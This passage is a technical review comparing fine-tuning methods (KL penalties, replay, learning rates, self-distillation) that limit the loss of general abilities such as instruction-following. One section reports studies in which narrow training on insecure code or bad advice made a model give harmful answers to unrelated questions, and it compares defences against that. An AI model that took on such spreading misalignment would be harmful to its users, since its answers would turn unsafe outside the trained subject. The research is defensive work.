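SFT lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 19.5 points and Llama's by 44.7. The KL penalty prevented one point of Qwen's loss and less than one point of Llama's, and it also reduced maths accuracy in both models. Clipping reduced maths accuracy about as much as the penalty did in Qwen and less in Llama, but it preserved nearly all of Qwen's IFEval score and most of Llama's.

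Most of the damage was to IFEval. The six other general tests mainly cover knowledge and reasoning, and their average rose under ordinary SFT, from 57.5 to 58.5 in Qwen and from 48.5 to 53.3 in Llama. With the KL penalty it rose less, to 57.7 and 51.8. Part of the fall on IFEval may come from a length limit. The models had learned to reason at length before answering, and Zhu and colleagues cut off IFEval responses at 4,096 tokens, compared with 10,240 on the other tests. A model still reasoning at that point would probably fail, but they don't report how often responses were cut off mid-reasoning.

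The warm-up variant recovered the lost maths accuracy but no longer gave the protection. Clipping limits each change relative to a recent copy of the model, so it can preserve only the abilities the model still has when clipping begins. A further round of RL on mathematics didn't repair the damage either. Afterwards, the models that had started with ordinary SFT scored 53.9 and 31.9 on IFEval, while those that had started with Proximal SFT scored 73.7 and 71.0.

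Holding the model to its original base protected instruction-following. When Zhu and colleagues never updated the saved copy, Qwen's IFEval score rose to 76.5, though the model learned far less mathematics. Other ways of restraining SFT did worse than no restraint. Dynamic fine-tuning, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, lowered the IFEval score to 47.3 and left the AIME 2024 score slightly below its starting level.

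The comparison between clipping and SFT is less clear than it looks in the table, because the two used different learning rates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.00002 for SFT and 0.000001 for Proximal SFT, although Proximal SFT made eight updates for every one in SFT. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report a run of ordinary SFT on Qwen at a quarter of its usual rate. IFEval then fell only to 68.9, which is about three quarters less than the loss at the usual rate, and the scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 dropped by less than a point each. Proximal SFT with its own rate tripled was still modestly better than this run, scoring 71.3 on IFEval and slightly more on both competitions. They report no run that combines the KL penalty with a lower learning rate.

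### Short tasks and small penalties

Riemer and colleagues obtained much better results from KL penalties. They fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 assistants, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five short writing tasks: simplifying a text, replying with empathy, asking a question that a passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing a headline. They used LoRA to train on 1,000 examples of one task at a time and repeated each run with seven random seeds.

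They combined the penalty with what they call approximate replay. They mixed in passages from an open collection of web text, as a substitute for the models' original training data, and trained the models to predict the next token in them. The table gives the results for every combination of penalty weight and replay, averaged over the four models. The first number in each cell is forgetting, the average drop in points over six benchmarks, including IFEval. The second is the gain on the trained task.

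| Penalty weight λ | No replay | 1 replay example per task example | 3 per task example | 7 per task example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 4.6 / 2.5 | 4.9 / 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 2.8 / 2.6 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 2.0 / 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 / 1.8 | −0.1 / 1.5 | −0.1 / 1.7 | 0.1 / 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.7 | −0.2 / 0.4 | −0.1 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.4 |

(For three replay examples without a penalty, the paper prints an average gain of 2.7, but its figures for the four models average 2.5.)

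The first column shows the effect of the penalty alone. A weight of 0.001 removed 45% of the forgetting without hurting task performance. A weight of 0.01 removed 92% of the forgetting but also more than a quarter of the task gain, and a weight of 0.1 removed all the forgetting but prevented most of the learning. The first row shows the effect of replay alone. One replay example per task example removed 65% of the forgetting and kept almost all of the gain, and more replay helped little.

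The penalty and replay worked well together at the lowest penalty weight. If each had removed the same share of forgetting as it did alone, a weight of 0.001 with one replay example would have left 2.9 points of forgetting, and the measured figure was 2.8. At 0.01, the penalty alone removed all but about a point of forgetting. Adding replay removed the rest, and the task gain fell slightly further.

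This is good evidence that a penalty can reduce forgetting without simply preventing learning, because at 0.001 the model learned at least as much as under ordinary SFT. It doesn't establish that a penalty is better than a smaller learning rate, since the researchers used one rate throughout. The tasks were also undemanding. Before training, the models already averaged about 81 on BERTScore, which Riemer and colleagues used to measure the gain by comparing the generated text with a reference text. Headline writing mostly requires an assistant to adjust the style of something it can already do.

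The paper also doesn't break the forgetting down by benchmark, so it's unclear how much of it came from IFEval. Without a penalty, the largest model lost an average of 20.9 points across six tests, which left it slightly below the untrained 1.5B model.

### Harmful training data

Narrow training can also damage a model's behaviour in a way that standard benchmarks don't measure. A model fine-tuned on one kind of subtly harmful example, such as insecure code, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would want to prevent this even when it doesn't know in advance which data will cause it.

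Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty for this purpose in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA for one epoch on about 5,400 examples of insecure code or of bad legal, medical or security advice. The penalty compared the model with its base on the same training data. Another language model judged the answers to 24 general questions and to questions from the trained subject. The table averages the published results over the four subjects.

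| Penalty weight λ | Harmful answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Harmful answers, trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 6.5% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 3.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

The last column measures how well the model learned the behaviour in its training data, even when that behaviour was undesirable. At a penalty weight of 0.03, harmful answers to general questions fell by 43%, while learning of the trained behaviour fell by only 4%. Incoherent answers fell by almost two thirds even at 0.01. The penalty therefore prevented much of the unwanted spread to general questions before it interfered much with the task, as its advocates would predict. Removing 90% of the harmful general answers required a weight of 0.1, which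 also cut learning of the trained behaviour nearly in half. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern at that weight. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are not reliable.

The penalty's protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which the misalignment spread after a small amount of further training without the penalty.

They then tried the same weight, 0.1, on three harmless tasks. In one, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions whose symbols had swapped meanings, so that, for example, + meant multiplication and × meant addition. In another, it answered questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. For the third, they trained a smaller model with RL on GSM8K, the set of school word problems.

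| Task | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| + and × exchanged | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| + and × exchanged, − and ÷ exchanged | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 |
| All four symbols reassigned in a cycle | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
| Faroese questions | 0.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| GSM8K, with RL | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing about the symbols' new meanings, but it learned the Faroese task at least as well as it did without the penalty. The small loss on GSM8K is within the variation between runs, but heavier penalties clearly reduced accuracy there. At a weight of 1, accuracy ended at 61.3%, below where it started.

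The penalty blocked the altered arithmetic but not the Faroese task, although both started with a score of zero. The Faroese answers are phrases from the passage, and scoring required an exact match, so a model that gave the right phrase inside a longer sentence would score zero even though it already gave the right words a fair probability. In the altered arithmetic, the base model gives a different answer a high probability. A penalty limits learning most in this situation, but even for an answer that starts at a probability of one in a million, the earlier reverse-KL formula predicts a final probability of 0.69 at this weight. The complete failure therefore suggests that something else also held the model back, such as the short training run or the pull toward the base model at other positions.

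Kaczér and colleagues penalised the squared distance between the tuned and base models' activations at every fifth layer, but this did not reduce harmful general answers, which stayed at 18.8% with the heaviest penalty weight. Changing the weight a hundredfold made almost no difference, so the penalty may have been too weak at every weight they tried.

Mixing ordinary instruction examples into the harmful data was more selective than the KL penalty. With 5% extra examples, harmful general answers fell to 2.2%, and the model still learned both the trained behaviour in full and the altered arithmetic. But 18.5% of its general answers were incoherent. The researchers also tried choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and leaving out refusals. This lowered harmful answers to 1.0% and incoherent ones to 13.4%, but the KL penalty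 gave far fewer incoherent answers, at 1.2%.

### Data close to the model's own output

The evidence from RL suggests that training on responses the model might have written itself is another way to avoid forgetting. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, tested whether such data are enough. They collected Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to mathematics problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them with as few changes as possible, keeping Qwen3-8B's style. They discarded any correction in which more than 60% of the text was new, which left about 4,000 pairs of wrong and corrected answers.

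| Training | Maths | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 83.0 |
| SFT on Gemini's own solutions | 41.0 | 79.6 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 47.3 | 81.5 |
| SFT on corrected answers | 50.5 | 80.0 |
| Reward-SFT on corrected answers | 45.3 | 83.7 |
| DPO on pairs | 46.9 | 84.7 |
| Surgical Post-Training on pairs | 52.1 | 84.8 |

SFT on the corrected answers improved the model's mathematics but lowered its IFEval score by 3 points, almost as much as SFT on Gemini's own solutions did. The difference was larger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where IFEval fell by 5 points with the corrected answers and by 11.5 with Gemini's solutions.

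The last three methods all compare the tuned model with its base through an implicit reward:

r = β × log [π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)]

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to give the corrected answer a higher reward than the wrong one. Reward-SFT uses only the corrected answer and minimises −log σ(r), where r is that answer's reward and σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). Its gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by β × (1 − σ(r)), so an answer has less influence on training as its probability rises above the base model's.

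Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and β is 0.1, as in the experiments. At the start, r is zero and the factor 1 − σ(r) is 0.5. The factor falls to 0.1 when r reaches about 2.2, which means the log-probability of the whole answer has risen by 22 nats. That takes an average increase of only 4.5% in each token's probability, whereas SFT would keep pushing every token's probability toward 1.

Lin and Han call this an "elastic tether" and conclude that a KL-constrained reward is critical for retaining knowledge. Their other description, automatic early stopping for each example, is more accurate, because the Reward-SFT loss contains no KL term and nothing in it pulls the model back if its responses to other prompts change. Reward-SFT also preserved the IFEval score, but the mathematics score ended 1.5 points below where it started.

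Surgical Post-Training preserved IFEval scores and improved mathematics by also training on the wrong answers. A corrected answer shares most of its text with the wrong one, so training on the corrected answer alone makes both more likely. The full method treats the two as a classification problem, raising the reward of the corrected answer and lowering that of the wrong one. These effects largely cancel on the shared opening, which concentrates the update on the tokens where the answers differ.

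Another comparison separates the effect of the data from that of the objective. Surgical Post-Training scored 82.6 on IFEval and 44.1 on mathematics when trained on 2,000 of Gemini's own solutions, and 84.1 and 49.0 when trained on 2,000 corrected answers. Using data closer to the base model's own output therefore made more difference to mathematics than to instruction-following.

However, the learning rate for Surgical Post-Training was a fifth of the rate for SFT in both Qwen and Llama. Lin and Han tuned the rates for the baselines, but they give no separate rate for Reward-SFT or DPO. That difference could explain some or all of the 3-point loss on IFEval, given what a fourfold reduction in learning rate did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

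### A smaller learning rate

A smaller learning rate is the simplest alternative to a penalty, because it requires no reference model, no extra forward pass and no general data in training. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller rate greatly reduces the loss of general ability while keeping similar accuracy on the target subject. They also compared L2 regularisation, LoRA, averaging model weights, and their own method, which weights tokens differently in the loss. Their method gave the best balance, but none of these methods removed the trade-off completely.

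Chen and colleagues reported that SFT at a smaller learning rate forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the trained task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, re-examined the case with the most severe forgetting in that study, Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on MMLU. They found a setting at which ordinary SFT learned more than the original SFT run, matched RL on MMLU, and caused essentially no forgetting.

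Other experiments used a smaller batch size as well as a lower learning rate. A batch is the group of examples used for each update, so smaller batches mean more updates over a fixed number of epochs. For example, cutting the batch from 32 examples to 8 gives four times as many updates, which can make up for some of the learning lost to a lower rate.

Qwen2.5-7B, trained to use software tools, scored 1.03 points lower on the new task with the gentler setting than with the more aggressive one, but kept 9.27 points more on general tests. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the 1.03-point difference is one question. In another experiment, a model trained on chemistry and then tool use learned both with the gentler setting. With the more aggressive setting, it reached 64.3% on tool use but forgot much of its chemistry.

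Joshi and colleagues chose their settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change on general tests. A developer who looked only at the new task would usually have chosen a higher rate and not noticed the forgetting. A penalty's weight also has to be tuned on some measure of general ability. Joshi and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, so their results don't show whether it gives a better trade-off than a lower rate.

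A low learning rate isn't always enough to protect general abilities. In their work on Anchored Learning, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 assistants on computer-generated maths problems. Standard SFT lowered the model's general performance by more than half. With a tenth of the learning rate, the 3B model rose from 18% to 93% on the new problems, but its average on general tests still fell from 57.1% to 49.6%. Anchored Learning, which moves the model through a series of nearby targets, reached the same accuracy with a general average of 53.3%. The 1.5B and 7B models also lost about 8 points at the low rate, and Anchored Learning's advantage was only about 2 points for each.

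### What could reconcile the results

The nominal weight of the penalty doesn't explain the differences between the studies. The least effective penalty had the largest weight.

| | Zhu and colleagues (Qwen) | Riemer and colleagues | Kaczér and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL weight | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Parameters trained | All | LoRA | LoRA |
| Training data | Long mathematical reasoning | Short writing tasks | Harmful code and advice |
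| General damage prevented | 5% | 92% | 91% |
| Learning on the task given up | 9% | 28% | 46% |

How much a penalty reduces learning is a better guide to its real strength than its nominal weight. The same weight can have very different effects if, for example, one program averages the penalty over the tokens of a response and another adds it up. Zhu and colleagues give neither a formula for their KL term nor its direction, but judged by the reduction in learning, their penalty was fairly weak. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, though. Riemer and colleagues prevented 45% of the forgetting with a penalty that didn't reduce learning, and in the misalignment experiments a weight of 0.03 prevented 43% of the harmful general answers while reducing learning by 4%.

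The studies also differ in the amount of training. Kaczér and colleagues trained on about 5,400 examples. Zhu and colleagues used the penalised Qwen model from step 900, after it had processed about 230,000 examples, counting repeats. In the maths experiments, the checkpoint for ordinary SFT came from step 700. A penalty slows learning, so a developer who chooses the checkpoint with the best task score may train the penalised model for longer and lose some of the protection.

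How far the new data are from what the base model would write probably matters too. Wang and colleagues argue that when the distance is large, the SFT loss and the penalty conflict throughout training. The model then either ends up at a compromise between the two or learns slowly. The altered arithmetic is the clearest example. Headlines and simplified texts are much closer to what an assistant already writes, so a penalty can preserve more general ability with less loss on the new task.

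The penalty may have failed to protect IFEval scores in the maths training because it was computed on maths problems. Clipping produced a Qwen model that was as good at mathematics as the penalised one and scored 18 points higher on IFEval. If the two models respond to maths problems in much the same way, a penalty computed on those problems will be about the same for both, so it can't steer training towards the one with the higher IFEval score. However, in the misalignment experiments, a penalty computed only on coding tasks reduced harmful answers to general questions from 4.0% to 0.4%, so protection can sometimes extend to very different prompts.

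## Replay and training on the model's own outputs

Most of the penalties described so far compare the tuned model with its base on prompts from the trained task, where the developer wants the model to change. A developer can instead compute the same penalty on general requests by adding them to the training data. This resembles replay, which mixes general or earlier examples into training on a new task. Riemer and colleagues used replay alongside a separate KL penalty, but a penalty computed on general requests can combine the two in a single term.

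### A penalty on general prompts

InstructReplay, the method that Shi and colleagues propose against the loss of instruction-following they had measured, has two stages.

1. Before fine-tuning, the base model writes one response to each of 9,600 general instructions, divided equally among instruction-following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. The method saves every response, right or wrong, up to a limit of 512 tokens.
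2. Each training step then uses 32 task examples and 32 saved responses. The task examples contribute the ordinary SFT loss. For the saved responses, the loss is the forward KL from the base model to the tuned model, averaged over the positions in each response.

With r for a general instruction and z for the saved response to it, the total is

loss = −log π(y | x) + λ × average over t of KL(π_base(· | r, z₁ … zₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | r, z₁ … zₜ₋₁))

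where the first term is also an average over tokens, and λ is 0.25. This is the familiar forward-KL penalty, computed on general prompts instead of task prompts.

A forward-KL penalty works like extra training tokens drawn from the base model, so the same method can work without an explicit KL term. In one variant, the model trains on the base model's saved responses with the ordinary SFT loss. At any position, the KL gradient with respect to the logits is π − π_base, and the SFT gradient averages to the same value over many tokens sampled from the base model. This kind of replay is therefore a noisier form of a forward-KL penalty.

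This equivalence requires enough samples. In 300 steps of 32 responses, the model trains on each saved response once. If it trained on a few responses repeatedly, it could learn their exact wording, as probably happened when Chen and colleagues reused a handful of the initial model's answers.

### Does the placement reduce the cost?

On a task prompt, the SFT loss and the penalty favor different probabilities at the same position. In the earlier example, the base model gives the correct token at a decisive position a probability of 0.01 and one wrong token 0.90. With forward KL at λ = 4, the mixture formula leaves the correct token at 0.21 and the wrong one at 0.72. General prompts have no demonstrated answers, so the penalty doesn't conflict with the SFT loss there. A sufficiently flexible model could fit the task completely and still match its base on every saved response. The penalty on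 general prompts can therefore reduce task performance only because both kinds of prompt share the same weights.

Shi and colleagues tested several placements on three assistants with three to four billion parameters. They trained each on biomedical articles and, separately, on documents about energy and engineering. "Facts learned" is the percentage-point rise in correct answers to 512 questions, as judged by three other models. "Forgetting" is the average drop in score across five general benchmarks, with gains counted as zero.

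| Added to SFT on the task | Facts learned | Forgetting | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.2 | 28.1 | −44.9 |
| KL on the task answers | 14.0 | 20.6 | −43.3 |
| KL on text written without a prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 | −14.2 |
| SFT on other authors' answers to general instructions | 15.7 | 7.5 | −7.4 |
| SFT on the base model's answers to the same instructions | 15.0 | 3.1 | −4.0 |
| KL on the base model's answers (InstructReplay) | 15.5 | 2.4 | −2.6 |

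A penalty applied to general instructions preserved nearly all instruction-following, while the same penalty applied to the task answers barely helped. After InstructReplay, SmolLM3-3B was asked to write a letter about voting in lowercase, and it wrote 195 words in lowercase.

The comparison isn't quite even, because task answers are short and the penalty on them covered only about a tenth as many positions as InstructReplay did. The penalty's overall weight was the same, since the loss averages over each response, but it constrained the model in fewer contexts. The unprompted text had exactly as many tokens as the saved responses, so length can't explain why it protected IFEval scores less well.

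The evidence on task accuracy is weaker. Models trained with the penalty on task answers gained 1.5 to 2.2 points less than with plain SFT in four of the six combinations of model and subject, and the same amount in the other two. With InstructReplay, they gained slightly more than with SFT in five combinations and 2 points less in one. This pattern is in the predicted direction, but when the researchers repeated InstructReplay three times, its results had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2 points. A penalty weight of 0.25 is also too small for a good test. By the mixture formula, a forward-KL penalty on the task at that weight leaves the correct token with a probability of 0.80, so the greedy answers the researchers scored would still be right.

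At λ = 4 on general prompts, Qwen3-4B gained 7.4 points on the engineering facts, compared with 8.8 under plain SFT, and SmolLM3-3B gained 4.7 compared with 7.6. The heavy penalty therefore reduced learning even on general prompts, and it brought no clear benefit, since forgetting was about as low at λ = 0.25 as at 4. The same weight on task prompts should make greedy decoding choose the wrong token in the example above, so a model would learn few facts that contradict its first guess. Shi and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of prompts at this weight.

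With the same instructions and loss, replaying other authors' answers caused more than twice as much forgetting as replaying the base model's own. In SmolLM3-3B, it lowered the MMLU score by 12 to 18 points. About half of the academic answers opened with an empty reasoning block, but removing these blocks and retraining did not restore the score. The gradient formula suggests a general reason. The tuned and base models are identical at the start of training, so the gradient from the base model's own answers averages zero, while another author's answers shift the model toward that author's habits from the first step.

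The general instructions covered the same broad kinds of task as the benchmarks, including instruction-following, mathematics and code. Shi and colleagues say they haven't tested abilities missing from the replay data, such as safe behaviour or the use of long documents. Replay, like varied task prompts, may protect only the abilities the developer thought to include.

### Text written without a prompt

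Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, fine-tune on the task examples together with texts that the base model writes when given only the start-of-text marker, so they do not have to choose prompts. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over whole texts x and penalise the forward KL between the base model and the fine-tuned model π. The only part of this KL that training can change is the average of −log π(x) over texts drawn from the base model, which is the pretraining loss on those texts. Training needs no second model in memory, because the samples already contain the information about the base model.

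They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a pretrained-only model, on worked mathematics problems. The general score averages a group of commonsense tests and three broader benchmarks.

| Training | General score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| SFT | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| SFT with the base model's own answers to the maths problems | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| SFT with original pretraining text | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| SFT with unprompted text, as many samples as maths examples | 27.4 | 26.0 |
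| SFT with unprompted text, half as many samples | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| SFT with L2 anchor | 27.3 | 28.4 |
| LoRA | 28.2 | 20.2 |

The table contains another test of placement. Training on the base model's own answers to the maths problems approximates a sampled forward-KL penalty on task prompts. The match is inexact because the researchers sampled at a lower temperature, which favours the most likely tokens. Training on these answers lowered the GSM8K score by 9.8 points, whereas training on the same number of unprompted texts lowered it by 3.5 and preserved more general ability. Bansal and Sanghavi explain that the task examples and the model's own answers push the model in different directions on the same input. Since the base model solved under 2% of the GSM8K problems, nearly all of its answers must have been wrong.

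The 3.5 points may come from training on fewer maths examples rather than from a conflict between old and new behaviour. The researchers held the number of training steps constant, so each added text replaced a maths example. With twice as many texts as maths examples, the GSM8K score fell to 22.5. With a tenth as many, it was 28.4 and the general score was 27.6, so a small sample was enough to prevent most of the forgetting.

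The best result overstates the advantage of unprompted text over an L2 anchor. Bansal and Sanghavi tried four amounts of text and reported the best, though they also tuned the anchor. With equal amounts of text and maths, unprompted text did no better than the anchor overall. Its clearest benefit was on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where plain SFT lowered the score from 25.6 to 11.5. The score was 23.2 with unprompted text, 18.9 with the anchor and 10.7 with real pretraining text. The researchers suspect that noise in the pretraining text caused the drop. It may also be that, as with answers written by others, training on text the model didn't write pulls it away from its original behaviour.

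The method also helped R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, when it was trained on medical questions. Its average on three medical tests rose from 41.6 to 48.1 with SFT alone and to 52.5 with unprompted text added. SFT lowered its score on the AIME mathematics competition from 45.0 to 35.8, while the combined training raised it to 51.7. The unprompted samples often contained "Wait", the word this model uses when it starts to correct itself. Its medical answers included the word 4.9 times on average before training, 2.4 times after SFT and 4.2 times after the combined training. But its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 49.0 to 43.4 with SFT and recovered only to 44.4 with the combined training.

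For an assistant, text the model writes unprompted is a less suitable sample than its answers to instructions. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, using unprompted text left a 14-point loss on IFEval, compared with less than 3 points when using the answers. Unprompted samples estimate the divergence over everything the model might write from nothing, but people who use an assistant start with a request in the chat format, and such requests are probably rare in those samples.

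### Self-distillation with a demonstration

Replay leaves the task examples unchanged and adds other examples to protect the model's other behaviour. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, changes what the model learns from the task examples. A model trained with RL forgets less because it learns from its own responses, but RL requires a reward. SDFT trains the model in a similar way using only demonstrations, with two copies of the model serving as student and teacher.

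1. The student receives the task prompt and writes a response.
2. The teacher's prompt contains the same question, a demonstrated answer to it, and a request to respond in its own way, including its thinking.
3. The teacher writes nothing. At each position in the student's response, the method computes the probability that the teacher would give to every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities at those positions toward the teacher's.
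5. The teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way, between 1% and 5%, toward the student's.

With c for the demonstration, the objective is to minimise

KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, c))

This is the reverse KL from the derivation, although the researchers report that forward KL worked best in practice. Updating the teacher gradually is a compromise, because a frozen teacher gave stable training but a worse student, and using the current student as the teacher made training unstable.

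A small example shows why the student might move less than under SFT. Suppose the question is 2 + 2, the base model gives each of three correct wordings a probability of 0.2, and wrong answers get the other 0.4. The demonstration is "4". A teacher that has read it will know the answer but may keep some of its own phrasing:

| Training target | "4" | "four" | "The answer is 4" | Reverse KL from base |
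|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Teacher (illustrative) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Closest fully correct policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The method depends on a teacher that uses the demonstration without copying it. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of examples without a demonstration and 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt. With the demonstration, its KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's responses and found valid reasoning in all 50.

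They then trained the same model separately on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. Each cell gives accuracy on the trained task, the IFEval score, and the average of six general tests including IFEval.

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 74.3 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 74.3 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 74.3 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 35.3 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 49.8 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 56.6 / 60.2 |
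| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 52.9 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 59.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 67.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 66.8 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 71.9 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 72.3 / 65.4 |

Models trained with SDFT learned every task better than those trained with SFT, and SDFT prevented 81% to 90% of the drop in IFEval scores. The repair stage is also a kind of replay, in which the model, after SFT, writes responses to general prompts and trains to match the base model's probabilities on them. This stage recovered between 38% and 62% of the drop, which suggests that preventing the damage is easier than undoing it.

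The size of SDFT's advantage partly reflects how the researchers chose the SFT runs. For each method, they kept the settings with the best accuracy on the new task, the practice Joshi and colleagues criticised. A gentler SFT run might have kept more of its IFEval score, but it probably wouldn't also have beaten SDFT on the new tasks.

The method also worked well with short demonstrations. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length, learned from medical examples without reasoning. SFT shortened its answers from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT kept the answers at about 4,200 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned about natural disasters from 2025. On questions that relied on these facts indirectly, such as which countries needed aid that year, SFT scored 80% and SDFT scored 98%. Here the teacher's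 prompt contained the source article as well as the answer.

SDFT can also transfer unwanted habits. The student sometimes begins a response with a phrase such as "Based on the text", although its own prompt contains no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly prevents this. The method also worked poorly for turning a model that doesn't reason aloud into one that does, since it relies on the model's existing way of writing.

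### When the model is a poor teacher

Training a model on its own responses doesn't guarantee that it will retain its abilities, because the teacher determines what the model learns from those responses. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which the teacher's prompt contains feedback or a correct solution. They compared SDPO with GRPO by training a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn.

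SDPO learned faster than GRPO but also forgot more. With a frozen teacher, SDPO raised the maths score from 32.7 to 56.4, while GRPO reached 44.7. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's maths score had fallen back to 34.4, and its tool-use score had fallen from 48.9 before training to 9.9. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category. When SDPO's teacher instead moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step, the highest rate Shenfeld and colleagues tried for SDFT, the model collapsed after the third subject and its scores stayed near zero.

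Wang and colleagues think that a fast-moving teacher picks up the student's errors and passes them back to the student. Even when they trained on mathematics alone, using the 5% teacher gave an average of 65.3 across five tests, below the untrained model's 67.4. When they instead kept the teacher frozen and updated it by a matching amount once every ten steps, the average was 71.8. The problem was therefore the teacher's constant movement, not the total amount it changed.

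Wang and colleagues also prove that a self-distillation target is at least as far from the base as the target of RL with a right-or-wrong reward, if both have the same success rate. The extra distance is the KL divergence between the two targets. In the 2 + 2 example, the teacher is 0.97 nats from the base and the closest fully correct policy is 0.51, so the preference for the wording "4" adds 0.46. SFT's target is further away, at 1.61. If forgetting increases with distance from the base, self-distillation should forget less than SFT and more than RL, which would reconcile these results with those for SDFT. But the proof covers only the targets, not the models that training produces. Wang and colleagues didn't compare SDPO with SFT, and their ten test sets don't include IFEval.

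Another difficulty is that the teacher has to learn from an example in its prompt, and small models do this badly. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on chemistry, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5 assistants with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Averaged over four training sets, SDFT's accuracy trailed SFT's by about 11 points on the two smaller models and by between 1 and 2 points on the largest. SDFT still caused slightly less forgetting. The average over 14 general tests fell from 42.8 to 41.5 with SDFT and to 40.5 with SFT. Koh, Lee and colleagues tuned the main settings on SFT and reused them for every method, which may have put SDFT at a disadvantage.

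Koh and colleagues examined what the small teachers were teaching by having them rewrite tool-use demonstrations in their own words. Only about 60% of the rewrites had the right answer, and some omitted the reasoning. To fix this, they had a somewhat larger model from the same family rewrite the demonstrations, discarded rewrites with a wrong answer, and used the rest for ordinary SFT. This raised average accuracy to 56.4%, compared with 52.2% for SFT on the original demonstrations and 44.1% for SDFT, and kept the general average at about 41.7.

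A stronger rewriter from another family was usually no better. Rewrites by Gemma-4-31B had the right answer more often than those by Qwen2.5-7B, but the small Qwen models assigned the Gemma rewrites lower probability. On science questions, models trained on the Gemma rewrites scored 60.8% and those trained on the Qwen rewrites scored 66.8%. On tool use, the two were almost equal. Koh and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 23 datasets and found a rank correlation of −0.85 between how far its policy had moved and how its scores changed on five tests outside mathematics. These were all SFT runs, so the correlation is better evidence that distance can distinguish one SFT run from another than Chen and colleagues' results are.

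Shi and colleagues included SDFT in their comparison, using models of three to four billion parameters. The models gained 8.5 points on new facts, little more than half the gain from SFT, and their IFEval scores still fell by about 26 points. They were trained for a single pass, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues typically used four for new facts, so they probably hadn't finished learning. With a simpler procedure, in which the base model rewrites each answer before training begins, the models gained 12.7 points and forgot less. By contrast, Shenfeld and colleagues found that training their 7-billion-parameter model on answers the teacher had prepared in advance worked less well than SDFT.

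### What each method requires

| Method | Prompts and data | Models | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructReplay | General instructions, without answers | The base model | One response per instruction, before training |
| Unprompted text | None beyond the task examples | The base model | Texts equal to 10–50% of the task examples, before training |
| SDFT | A demonstration for each task prompt | A base model that learns well from examples in its prompt | A new response for every example, throughout training |
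| Rewriting by a larger model | Demonstrations with answers that a program can check | A larger model from the same family | One rewrite per demonstration, before training |

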